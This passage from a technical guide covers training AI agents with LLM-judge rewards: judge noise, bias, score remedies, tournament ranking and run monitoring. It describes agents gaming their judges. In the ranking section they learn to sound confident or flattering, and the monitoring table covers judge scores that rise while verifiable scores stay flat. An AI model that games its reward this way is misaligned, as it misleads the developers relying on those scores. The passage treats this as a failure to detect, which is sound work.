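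Zhu and Kang come closest with a database task in which the model refines a query over several turns. They took 600 questions from a public dataset, found errors in 62% of them, and trained models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the originals had 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy. These were natural human errors in the reference data, and they recurred every time a question came up, so the result applies more to flawed answer keys than to an inconsistent judge.

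Two other tests involve longer sequences of actions. In Yao and colleagues' cooking game, the agent did worse with random step scores than with none, apparently only because the scores added variance. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) rewarded agents in sparse-reward environments using models that compare images with text, and found that false positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did.

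The formula for J should carry over to agents whenever the judge gives one random pass-or-fail verdict per attempt, because it doesn't depend on how many steps the attempt took. The tolerance figures are less likely to carry over. With perfect verdicts, detecting the better search at step 3 in the earlier example took about 1,570 attempts per option. A judge with J = 0.5 halves the difference in pass rates, which raises the number to about 6,300. Running that many attempts is feasible for short programs but takes a lot of compute for an agent that needs dozens of tool calls per attempt.

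J can be much lower for verdicts on single steps than for verdicts on whole attempts. RLAnything's untrained judge had 47% agreement on ALFWorld. If good and bad steps were equally common, its J would have been 2 × 0.47 − 1 = −0.06, and training on its votes alone would not have pushed the agent in a useful direction.

Before training, a developer can have experts label 100 good and 100 bad attempts from the pilot and count the judge's errors. For the judge in the first example, this would estimate J as 0.5, give or take about 0.12. Reading the false positives would show whether they share a feature the agent could learn to produce. If a program can check some of the tasks, the developer can also train two copies of the agent on them, one with the program's verdicts and one with the judge's, then compare the two using the program.

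## Making a judge's scores steadier

If a judge is too noisy, the developer can improve its scores before changing anything else in the training. The table lists the remedies in roughly the order to try them. Most reduce noise, but few reduce bias. Steadier scores can make a bias more harmful because the agent learns to exploit it faster.

| Remedy | Effect on noise | Effect on bias | Main cost |
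|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower questions, with evidence | Usually reduces it | Can reduce it | Writing and testing rubrics |
| Weights fixed in advance | Reduces it | None | Some design work |
| Repeated scoring | Reduces the part that differs between calls | None | More judge calls |
| Several different judges | Reduces it | Reduces only biases the judges don't share | More calls and more models |
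| Expected scores | Removes the randomness of the final score token | None | Access to token probabilities |
| A trained scoring model | Removes variation between calls | Depends on the training labels | Labeled data and training |

### Asking narrower questions

To give a single overall score, a judge must weigh several qualities together, and it may weigh them differently on each call. Chen and colleagues therefore split their rubrics for reasoning and drafting into four to six criteria, each scored from 1 to 7. Software combines the scores with a geometric mean, so that good writing makes up less for poor substance than it would with an ordinary mean. Scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 5.0 but a geometric mean of 4.2. A response that isn't the requested type of document gets 0 whatever its other scores.

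The geometric mean is more sensitive than the ordinary mean to noise in low scores. If the judge changes the 1 in this example to a 2, the geometric mean rises by 0.62 and the ordinary mean by 0.20. Developers who use the geometric mean should check the rescoring variance of the combined score as well as of each criterion.

Giving a judge evidence also narrows the question it has to answer. A judge cannot reliably tell whether a legal claim is true without looking anything up, so Chen and colleagues' rubrics grade only the quality of the reasoning. A separate reward covers factuality. To compute it, the software splits a report into single claims, and a judge compares each claim with the documents cited in the same paragraph. A supported claim earns 1, a partly supported one 0.5, and a contradicted one 0. The reward is the average over all claims, so independent errors on single claims partly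 cancel.

Programs can do some of the scoring. *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents on computer tasks, and on some of them code checks count for 0.7 of the score and a judge using a rubric counts for 0.3. The 0.3 weight multiplies the variance of the judge's noise by 0.3² = 0.09, but it shrinks the judge's signal by the same factor, so the combined score is steadier only if the code checks also distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

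To control costs, Chen and colleagues use small judges for simple questions and switch to larger ones only when better prompts and rubrics don't make the scores reliable enough. They reserve full reasoning for the hardest judgments. They also group related questions into one call, such as several claims to check against the same document, after testing how many the judge can handle. They cache cited documents locally to avoid downloading them repeatedly.

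### Finding the prompt that trains best

The most accurate judge prompt doesn't always produce the best model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions, using judges with 3 and 20 billion parameters. They changed one feature of the judge's prompt at a time, then had a stronger model grade the trained models on four test sets. The table shows how often each change gave a higher average score.

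| Change to the prompt | 3B judge | 20B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Give the verdict before the explanation instead of after it | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8, with 2 ties |
| Score one criterion per call instead of all at once | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the number of comparisons each method wins is more informative than any single comparison. With the 20B judge, training on ratings produced better models than training on true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, although the ratings agreed less with the labels of three stronger models. The two agreement figures are not strictly comparable, because a rating one point off still counts as 90% correct.

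The result for explanations contradicts the common advice to have a judge reason before it scores. Samarinas and colleagues, for example, found that reasoning first made SLATE's judge more consistent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then give a verdict to match it. Neither order worked clearly better for the stronger judge, so developers have to test the order on their own judge.

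Scoring all the criteria in one call saves money, but it made the weak 3B judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the first part of the list. On science questions, the share of groups in which all eight responses got the same reward rose from 4.7% to 25.3% for one trained model and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. With the 20B judge, these shares rose by at most 3.3 percentage points.

Even a group with unequal rewards can contain many ties. Suppose a judge gives six responses 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 are tied. GRPO gives the first six responses the same advantage of +0.47, so the update cannot favor the best of them. Rating responses on a 0-to-10 scale reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' settings, which probably explains much of its benefit.

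Fewer ties are not always better, because noise can break ties too. When Chen and colleagues build pairs of better and worse outputs for an earlier training stage, they drop pairs whose factuality scores differ by less than 0.10, since such gaps may be noise. Frequent ties may also do less harm than one would expect. In one of Zhang and colleagues' medical runs, leaving out the explanation raised the share of tied pairs from 34.8% to 69.4%, but the trained model scored about the same. A finer scale is therefore worth keeping only if rescoring the same attempts shows that the extra differences between scores are not just noise.

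### Fixing the weights in advance

Splitting a score into parts doesn't help much if the judge then decides how much each part counts. Suppose a travel plan scores 9 out of 10 for one traveler's satisfaction and 3 for another's. Equal weights give 6.0, but if the judge puts 60% of the weight on the first traveler, the same plan gets 6.6.

Zheng and colleagues avoid this with DECOMPR, which sets the weights before anyone scores a plan. A parser reads the request and estimates how hard each traveler i is to satisfy, counting strict requirements, preferences and conflicts with the others. The difficulty d_i then determines the traveler's weight:

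$$w_i = \frac{e^{d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{d_j/\tau}}$$

A larger τ makes the weights more equal. With difficulties of 5, 1 and 3 and τ = 2, the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If a plan's satisfaction scores for these travelers are 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80, its overall score is 0.55, compared with 0.72 under equal weights. The evaluation handles each traveler separately, using tools to check facts and programs to check constraints, and leaves only the softer preferences to the judge.

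Zheng and colleagues measured how much a plan's score changed with rewording under different methods. The table shows the variance in scores for medium- and high-quality plans, with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge.

| Scoring method | Two travelers | Eight travelers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Rubric with fixed weights | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Yes-or-no checklist | 1.10 | 2.22 |
| Score per traveler, judge chooses weights | 0.61 | 0.96 |
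| Score per traveler, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Score per traveler, DECOMPR weights (τ = 5) | 0.64 | 0.75 |

For eight travelers, the variance was a third higher when the judge chose the weights than when the weights were equal, even though the scores for each traveler were identical. For two travelers, the simple overall score was the steadiest. The checklist was the least steady in both cases, because small changes in wording can flip a yes to a no.

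Zheng and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model with four of these methods as rewards. Group utility, their measure of how well a plan serves the travelers, was 6.17 before this training. It rose to 7.07 with DECOMPR, 6.50 with one overall score, 6.31 with the rubric and 6.28 with the checklist. Fairness rose from 48.11 to 49.82 with DECOMPR but fell to about 46 with the other three.

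Steadier scores cannot explain all of this gain. The fixed rubric was nearly as steady as DECOMPR, yet training with it produced a slightly worse model than training with the overall score. DECOMPR also checks facts with tools, and it gives more weight to the travelers who are hardest to satisfy, which could improve fairness directly. Zheng and colleagues didn't train a model with equal weights, so we don't know how much the weights contributed. DECOMPR's advantage grows with difficulty only for fairness, although they report the trend without that qualification. Its lead over the overall score in group utility fell from 11% on easy tasks to 6% on hard ones.

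For the research agent, the developer could decide in advance that accuracy counts for 50%, completeness for 30% and clarity for 20%. The weights can vary between questions, as long as all eight attempts at a question get the same ones. Poorly chosen weights would still push the agent in the wrong direction, but they would do so consistently, and the developer could inspect them.

### Scoring each attempt several times

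Averaging repeated scores is the most direct remedy for noise, and OpenClaw-RL does this with its votes on single steps. If a single score has an error variance of σ² and the errors of any two calls have a correlation of ρ, the average of m scores has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]$$

Averaging four calls cuts the variance to a quarter if their errors are independent, but if the errors are correlated, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many calls are averaged. The table gives the chance that, in a group of 8, an attempt one standard deviation from the mean gets an advantage with the right sign. It starts from a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5.

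| Calls per attempt | Ratio, ρ = 0 | Right sign, ρ = 0 | Ratio, ρ = 0.3 | Right sign, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 78% | 0.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 86% | 0.77 | 83% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 93% | 1.05 | 86% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 98% | 1.29 | 89% |
| No limit | – | 100% | 1.67 | 92% |

At ρ = 0.3, no number of calls removes more than 70% of the variance.

A judge's errors are correlated across calls when something in the text causes them, such as a phrase the judge overrates. Zheng and colleagues' measurements suggest how large these correlated errors can be. Across their three judges, scores for the better plans for eight travelers had a variance of 1.10 when the wording changed and 0.42 when it didn't. The errors behind the 0.68 difference would recur on every call with the same text, which makes ρ about 0.62. Repeated calls with that text could then remove at most 38% of the variance. Giving the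 judge a different rewording on each call would average out the wording errors too, but another model would have to write the rewordings.

The developer could also spend the same money on more attempts. In the simplest case, with independent errors and no division by the standard deviation, the variance of the update is proportional to the signal variance plus the noise variance divided by m, and inversely proportional to the number of attempts. The most efficient number of calls is then

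$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}} \times \frac{\text{cost of an attempt}}{\text{cost of a judge call}}}$$

If the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.5 and an attempt takes 10 times as much compute as a judge call, the formula gives √20 ≈ 4.5 as the best number of calls per attempt. Using four calls instead of one then reduces the compute needed for an equally precise update by 36%. If an attempt takes only as much compute as a call, the best number is 1.4, and using four calls instead of one increases the compute by 25%. Repeated scoring is usually worthwhile for agents because one attempt takes many steps, unless the judge is much larger than the agent or scores every step. The formula leaves out another benefit of more attempts, which is that they may include a success when the first eight had none.

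For pass-or-fail verdicts, the developer can take a majority vote instead of an average. The earlier judge passes 30% of bad reports and fails 20% of good ones. If it votes three times with independent errors, these rates fall to 22% and 10%, and J rises from 0.5 to 0.68. But voting also makes the judge's usual verdict on a report more frequent, even when that verdict is wrong. If the judge passes a particular bad report 60% of the time, a majority of three will pass it 65% of the time. Averaging the three verdicts keeps that report's expected reward at 0.6 and allows four possible scores instead of two.

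### Mixing different judges

Averaging scores from different judges reduces the effects of both random noise and each judge's stable preferences, while averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces only the noise. In Sunkavalli's essay-scoring audit, each judge's preferences for particular essays accounted for 14.3% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated scores accounted for 7.8%. Four calls to one judge would leave unwanted variance equal to 14.3 + 7.8/4 ≈ 16.3% of the original total, while one call to each of four judges would leave (14.3 + 7.8)/4 ≈ 5.5%.

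Every judge must score every attempt in the group. If the software sent each attempt to a randomly chosen judge, differences in the judges' severity would add noise to the advantages instead of canceling out.

Mixing judges does not correct errors they share. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges from three model families on 624 citations in a long report with planted errors. Each judge decided whether a cited source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, and human reviewers checked all 1,248 reference answers. Pairs of judges agreed on 76.9% to 93.6% of decisions, so their errors partly differed. But all eight were too strict about relevance. They judged 42.9% to 72.0% of the sources relevant, compared with 79.3% in the reference answers, so an average of their verdicts would also be too strict.

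A better prompt might correct this shared error. The instructions for relevance also asked whether the source supported the claim, which was supposed to be a separate question. Leung and colleagues found that this overlap caused most disagreements about relevance.

The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the third-cheapest, GPT-5-mini, was the most accurate at judging relevance. No judge was clearly better than the others at judging factual support. Leung and colleagues suggest combining judges that disagree but don't test the idea.

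*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines judges' scores, weighting the judges differently for each example. Across 16 combinations of judges and datasets, its rank correlation was on average 0.039 higher than the strongest single judge's, and it improved on that judge in 12 of them. On the first 10, it beat a mixture with equal weights by 0.079. Adding judges may therefore not be enough, because giving a weak judge the same weight as a strong one can add more error than it removes. The best way to combine judges also depended on the task and the judges available.

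### Using the judge's probabilities

A judge's score is usually one sampled token, but the model assigns a probability to every token it could have written. Suppose it gives a report a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8. Sampling the score adds a variance of 0.49. The software can avoid this noise by using the expected score, 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1, which it can calculate from a single call.

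Always taking the most likely score would also remove the sampling noise, but it would create ties, because two different distributions can have the same most likely score (*TrustJudge*, 2025). For example, if a second report has a 30% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of an 8, both reports get a 7, even though the first has an expected score of 7.1 and the second has 6.9.

For a yes-or-no judge, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the probability of "yes" as a share of the total for both answers:

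$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in \text{yes}} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in \text{yes}} q(v) + \sum_{v \in \text{no}} q(v)}$$

Here q(v) is the probability of token v, and each sum covers the different ways of writing the answer. Some commercial services return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a ten-point scale but could leave out some of the scores on a hundred-point one.

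The evidence mostly favors expected scores, which average the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Liu and colleagues found that expected scores usually did better than single decoded scores. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) used a language model to score companies' climate disclosures and found that expected scores separated top-rated companies from the rest more clearly. Both studies tested judging, so they don't show how much an agent would gain from being trained on such scores.

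The method works less well when the judge reasons first. The reasoning is itself a random sample, and by the time the judge writes its score, it has often settled on one number. The variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{score} \mid \text{reasoning})\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{reasoning}]\big)$$

The expected score removes only the first. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that reasoning often made the distribution so narrow that the mean was close to the most likely score. Leaving out the reasoning often improved results, in one case by 6.5 percentage points when the judge used the mean. A developer can therefore compare a judge that reasons and scores several times with one that scores immediately and uses the expected score, which takes much less compute.

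### Training a scoring model

A developer with labeled examples can train a model that outputs a score directly. Because the model doesn't sample text, it gives the same attempt the same score every time.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, compared such a model with a prompted judge. Their method, TraceLift, trains a planner that writes reasoning for coding problems. A second model, which doesn't change during training, turns the reasoning into a program. The reward is

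$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,q\,u$$

V is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and q is the quality score for the reasoning. The uplift u is how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate compared with no reasoning. The scoring model learned from 6,000 problems, each with one good piece of reasoning and several versions of it with planted errors. The table gives average results on four coding benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter planner.

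| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 52.28% |
| Tests, plus prompted judge's score × uplift | 51.54% |
| Tests, plus trained model's score without uplift | 51.55% |
| Tests, plus trained model's score × uplift | 54.89% |

The prompted judge did slightly worse than no judge. It gave the highest possible score to 573 of 600 samples, so its main problem was ties, and averaging more calls would hardly have helped. A stronger judge might have used more of the scale, and a tournament, in which the judge compares attempts directly, might also have broken the ties. The trained model's scores helped only when Han and colleagues combined them with the uplift, a measurement of whether the reasoning was useful. Without the uplift, the trained model did no better than the prompted judge.

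The uplift is a noisy estimate from a few runs of the second model. Averaging three runs gave 54.89%, compared with 53.75% for one run and 53.18% for five. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging five runs smooths out useful differences. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because the gap between three and five runs is only about 21 of 1,228 problems.

A trained scoring model can still be biased. Here, a language-model judge that could see the correct answers wrote the labels, so the scoring model may have learned that judge's preferences. In a test on mathematics, it ranked good reasoning above flawed reasoning in 99% of pairs, but the flaws were planted and of the same kinds as those in its training data. As the agent improves, it will produce work unlike those examples, so the developer would need to keep retraining the scoring model on recent attempts, preferably labeled by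 experts.

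## Ranking attempts instead of scoring them

GRPO uses only the differences between scores in a group, so a developer can instead have the judge compare two attempts at the same question and pick the better one. This can be less noisy than scoring each attempt alone, because errors that affect both attempts cancel. Suppose the judge's strictness varies from call to call with a variance of 0.6, and each attempt has its own error with a variance of 0.4. If the judge scores two attempts in separate calls, the difference between their scores has a noise variance of 2 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 2.0. If it reads both in one call, the strictness cancels and the noise variance is only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

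Comparing attempts can also reveal differences that a coarse scale hides. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 different values and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. Direct comparisons of 7,000 pairs recovered some of the lost differences.

Comparisons are also noisy, though. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare closely matched answers to 29 questions 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same pair. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, favored the answer shown first on 72% of the questions.

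### How ArenaRL runs a tournament

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on travel planning and research reports, where no program can check the result. For one example question, they scored a group of attempts once, then rescored each attempt repeatedly to measure the judge's noise. The noise was about as large as the spread of scores within the group. That spread already includes the noise, so the real differences between attempts may have been close to zero. One question is weak evidence, but noise is likely to outweigh the real differences on other questions too once the agent improves and its scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9.

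ArenaRL's judge reads the question, a rubric, and the reasoning, tool calls and answer from two attempts. It scores both attempts in one call, then scores them again in the opposite order, and the software adds each attempt's two scores. Suppose attempt A deserves 7.0 and B deserves 7.5, but the judge adds 1 to whichever comes first. With A first, the scores are 8.0 for A and 7.5 for B, so A wins. With B first, they are 7.0 for A and 8.5 for B. The totals are 15 for A and 16 for B, so B wins overall, because each attempt received the extra point once.

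Zhang and colleagues tested five tournament formats with groups of 8. The win rate is how often two language models preferred the trained agent's work to a reference attempt by a strong commercial model, excluding ties.

| Format | How it ranks the attempts | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | Compares each attempt with one reference attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | Pairs attempts with equal records for three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
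| Double elimination | Drops an attempt after two losses | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | Seeds by reference, then drops an attempt after one loss | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | Counts each attempt's wins | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded format did almost as well as comparing all pairs and used half as many comparisons. These rates have a sampling error of up to about 3 points with 250 test questions, so the order of the top three formats could be due to chance.

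In a random knockout draw of eight attempts, the two best meet in the first round one time in seven, and the loser can then finish no higher than fifth. ArenaRL addresses this by seeding the draw. It has the agent make one attempt at temperature 0 as a reference and compares the other seven with it. The resulting scores set the seeds. In the first round, the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the seventh, and so on. The three rounds take another 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons. ArenaRL uses accumulated scores to rank attempts eliminated in the same round.

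The software turns ranks into rewards, counting the best attempt as rank 0:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

For N = 8, the rewards run from 1 down to 0 in steps of 1/7, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.327. GRPO's formula then gives these advantages:

| Place | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | +1.53 | +1.09 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |

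Every group gets the same eight numbers, whatever the attempts are like.

### How much of the gain comes from ranking

In the main experiment, with groups of 16, ArenaRL reached a win rate of 41.8% on the travel tasks. GRPO with single scores reached 16.4%, no better than the model it started from. But the two methods differed in more than ranking. GRPO's judge read only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge also read the reasoning and tool calls. The final evaluation took these into account too. One of the two evaluating models, Qwen3-Max, was also the judge in training. The models' evaluations agreed with human evaluations 73.9% of the time.

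On research reports, the win rates were 64.3% for ArenaRL and 25.2% for GRPO, counting only the tasks on which the agent produced a valid report. ArenaRL's agent produced one on 99% of the 100 tasks and GRPO's on 17%, so GRPO's win rate is based on about 17 reports, perhaps on the easier tasks. If missing reports counted as losses, the win rates would be about 64% and 4%. Much of that gap comes from how often each agent finished the task, which a program could check and reward without a judge.

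*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, helps separate the causes. It reports results for travel agents trained with two methods that compare only final answers. Comparing all pairs gave 32.2%, and comparing each answer with a random reference gave 25.8%. Comparison alone may therefore explain about 16 of the 25 points between GRPO and ArenaRL. Comparing all pairs took 960 judge calls per training cycle, while scoring took 128.

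Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Reasoning Arena*, though on single answers instead of agents. They trained a model on problems with checkable answers and called a judge only when all eight attempts at a problem were right or all were wrong. The judge read the reasoning both when scoring and when ranking, and the final tests had known answers. The average result was 46.3 without a judge, 51.3 with judge scores and 53.5 with a ranking based on comparing all pairs. The scoring judge apparently had only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), so a finer scale might have closed part of the 2.2-point gap between scoring and ranking.

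### Repeating the tournament

One bad verdict can distort the result of a single knockout, so *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs several tournaments per group, with a new random draw each time. An attempt earns a point for every round it wins, and its total is rescaled so that the best attempt in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0. One knockout among eight attempts takes 7 judge calls but leaves the four first-round losers tied at zero, and further tournaments separate them. In another version, the judge reads four attempts at a time and picks two.

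Yang and colleagues kept the model, training data and judge the same and changed only how judgments became rewards. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a set of report-writing tasks, after one and two passes through the training data.

| Reward | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per attempt | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Separate criterion scores, each normalized (GDPO) | 40.6 | 50.7 |
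| All pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, best of 10 settings | 52.3 | 55.1 |
| Tournaments, average of 10 settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |

The best setting beat comparing all pairs by 4.5 points after the second pass, but the average setting beat it by only 1.2. Each result comes from one training run, so picking the best of ten overstates the gain a developer should expect. More repeats didn't consistently help. With pairwise knockouts, for example, three tournaments gave 47.8 and four gave 55.0. GDPO's result also shows that scoring can match comparing all pairs when the software handles the criteria separately.

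The benchmark's evaluator was the same model as the training judge. When Yang and colleagues evaluated the first-pass agents with a different model, the four knockout settings scored 38.6 to 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and at most 33.5 for scoring, so the advantage over scoring was not specific to one judge. However, training with three tournaments per group took 68 hours, compared with 11 for scoring and 89 for all pairs.

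### From ranked attempts to single steps

A rank still gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. In ArenaFlow, the judge also lists the steps that contributed most to each win. The software gives more weight to steps listed in later rounds, where the opponents are stronger, and adds up the weights for each step. It then divides by the highest total in the attempt, which gives a credit g between 0 and 1. The advantage of step k in attempt i becomes

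$$A_{i,k} = A_i + \max(A_i, 0)\, g_{i,k}$$

Suppose the winner of an eight-attempt tournament has an advantage of +1.53. If the judge listed step 4 in all three rounds, that step's credit is 1 and its advantage doubles to +3.06. If the judge listed step 7 only in the first round, and that round has a weight of 0.23, the step's advantage is +1.88. Steps the judge never listed keep +1.53. Good steps in an attempt with a negative advantage get no extra credit, so ArenaFlow doesn't solve the problem of good steps in failed attempts.

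Without initial supervised training, ArenaFlow won 55.4% of travel comparisons and ArenaRL won 35.9%. ArenaFlow's win rate fell to 48.6% without step credit and to 41.2% without its other addition, a library of written strategies the agent can reuse, so the library contributed more. The step labels require little extra computation because they come from comparisons the judge already makes.

Three human experts labeled the important steps in 200 comparisons. The experts chose 82.4% of the steps the judge listed, and the judge listed 76.8% of the steps the experts chose. This agreement shows that people find the judge's labels reasonable, but it doesn't show that the labeled steps changed the outcome.

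### What a ranking loses or invents

Ranks discard the size of differences. If one attempt succeeds and seven fail, GRPO with outcome rewards gives the success +2.65 and each failure −0.38. A ranking gives the success only +1.53 and gives the best failure +1.09, which encourages work that failed. Zhou and colleagues partly avoid this by using correctness rewards whenever a group contains both successes and failures. For the other groups, they estimate a strength β for each attempt with the Bradley–Terry model:

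$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

An attempt whose strength is 1 higher than another's has a 73% chance of beating it. Unlike ranks, strengths can be close together or far apart, but they still reflect how regularly an attempt wins, not how much better it is. The model also works when the judge has compared only some of the pairs. In one version, the judge compares each new attempt only with the current best, median and worst. This takes at most 18 comparisons for 8 attempts and gave an average result of 53.9.

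Rankings also create differences where none exist. ArenaRL allows no ties, so eight equally good reports still get advantages from +1.53 to −1.53. Noisy scores can also do this after normalization, but judges are especially unlikely to call a tie when they compare answers directly. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues gave four open-weight judges pairs of answers that followed instructions equally well. The judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time when they scored them separately.

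When Tripathi and colleagues made the losing answer in a pair more assertive, wordy or flattering, it became the winner in about 35% of direct comparisons and 9% of comparisons based on separate scores. They showed the answers in both orders, so position bias doesn't explain the difference. An agent that trains on such comparisons could learn to sound confident instead of doing better research. Zhou and colleagues let their judge declare ties, but this helps only if the judge uses that option.

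Preferences can be circular too. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the winner of a knockout then depends on the draw. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that even GPT-4 had this problem to a significant degree, and that earlier efforts to fix it with six different prompts brought limited improvement. Comparing all pairs would at least give each of the three attempts one win. Expected scores avoid circular rankings because each attempt gets a single number. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found fewer circular preferences with GPT-4o than with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, so a stronger judge should reduce the problem.

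Comparison works worst when two outputs are nearly identical. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict what a computer environment, such as a terminal, would return after an agent's action. For one reward, a judge decided whether the new model's prediction or the original model's was closer to the real output. The model improved slowly because the judge's preference was unstable when both predictions were plausible. For another reward, a kind of Turing test, the judge had to tell the prediction from the real output. The model barely improved, since there is no right answer when the two are almost the same. Training was stable when the reward combined scores on five criteria with program checks. The program checks and the finer scale may explain part of that success, so the result doesn't show that scoring is always better.

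### When to rank and when to score

Scoring is the better choice when a program can check the result, when many attempts are equally good, or when a serious fault such as an invented source should count the same in every group. Ranking is worth trying when the judge's scores bunch together even though experts see clear differences between the attempts. The two also combine well. For the research agent, programs could check that a report exists and its citations are real, and a tournament could then rank the reports that pass.

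Before training, a developer can use saved attempts to test whether ranking works better than scoring. The judge compares about 100 pairs of attempts at the same question, twice in each order, and also scores each attempt twice. Ranking has an advantage if repeated comparisons give the same winner more often than repeated scores do, and experts agree with those winners at least as often as with the winners by score.

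The test should also account for the judge's compute. A seeded tournament for 8 attempts takes 14 comparisons, or 28 calls in both orders, and each call reads two attempts. The judge reads each attempt seven times on average, so a fair comparison would average seven separate scores per attempt, which could raise a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 to as much as 3.5. The scoring methods in these experiments did not average repeated scores, so it is unknown whether ranking would still do better at equal compute. For long attempts, the judge's context window may rule out comparing them in pairs, since Zhou and colleagues note that two complete reasoning records can exceed 160,000 tokens.

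## Monitoring the run and testing the trained agent

The judge's average score can rise while the agent doesn't improve, so a developer needs other measurements during the run and a separate test at the end. The table lists signs to watch for. Entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's output is, and the gradient norm is the size of the gradient used for each update.

| Sign | Likely meaning | Response |
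|---|---|---|
| Rewards vary less within groups | Tasks are too easy or too hard, or attempts have become alike | Change the mix of tasks and read some attempts |
| Entropy jumps or swings | The agent's reasoning is breaking down | Return to an earlier checkpoint and make smaller updates |
| Gradient norm spikes | Training is unstable, or gaming has begun | Pause and compare new attempts with old ones |
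| Reasoning would fit any question | The agent relies on a template | Drop tasks with little signal or weaken the drift penalty |
| Judge's score rises, verifiable score doesn't | The agent is gaming the judge | Fix the judge and restart from before the gap opened |
| Judge's signal-to-noise ratio falls | Attempts are more alike, or the judge is less consistent | Average more scores or add harder tasks |

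### Warning signs of a collapse

Several of these signs come from an early study, *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on a one-turn gambling task, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a slippery grid called FrozenLake, and WebShop. On the simpler tasks, agents often improved at first, and then their performance collapsed. Their reasoning was varied early in training but later repeated a few fixed phrases, a failure the paper calls the Echo Trap.

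The spread of rewards often shrank before the average reward fell. With PPO on FrozenLake, the spread dropped sharply at cycle 40, while the average reward collapsed only at cycle 90. On Sokoban both fell together near cycle 10, so the spread gave no warning. Entropy declined steadily in healthy runs and rose or fluctuated in failing ones. Runs seldom recovered once the gradient norm spiked. On FrozenLake the spike came at cycle 90, the same cycle as the collapse in average reward, which was too late for an early warning.

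Wang and colleagues delayed or prevented the collapse by training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping 75% of the tasks extended stable training from 100 to 140 cycles, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. This filtering helped less with GRPO.

### Varied reasoning that ignores the question

Entropy can look healthy while the reasoning is useless. Suppose the research agent begins every attempt by planning to "find reliable sources and compare them", each time in new words. The wording varies, but it has nothing to do with the question. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, call this template collapse. They separate the two kinds of variety with a standard identity:

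$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here X is the agent's full input, including the question, and Z is the agent's reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning. Entropy monitoring tracks H(Z | X), the variety among attempts at the same input. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input.

To estimate it, the software takes the reasoning from each attempt and calculates how probable the model finds it after every question in the batch:

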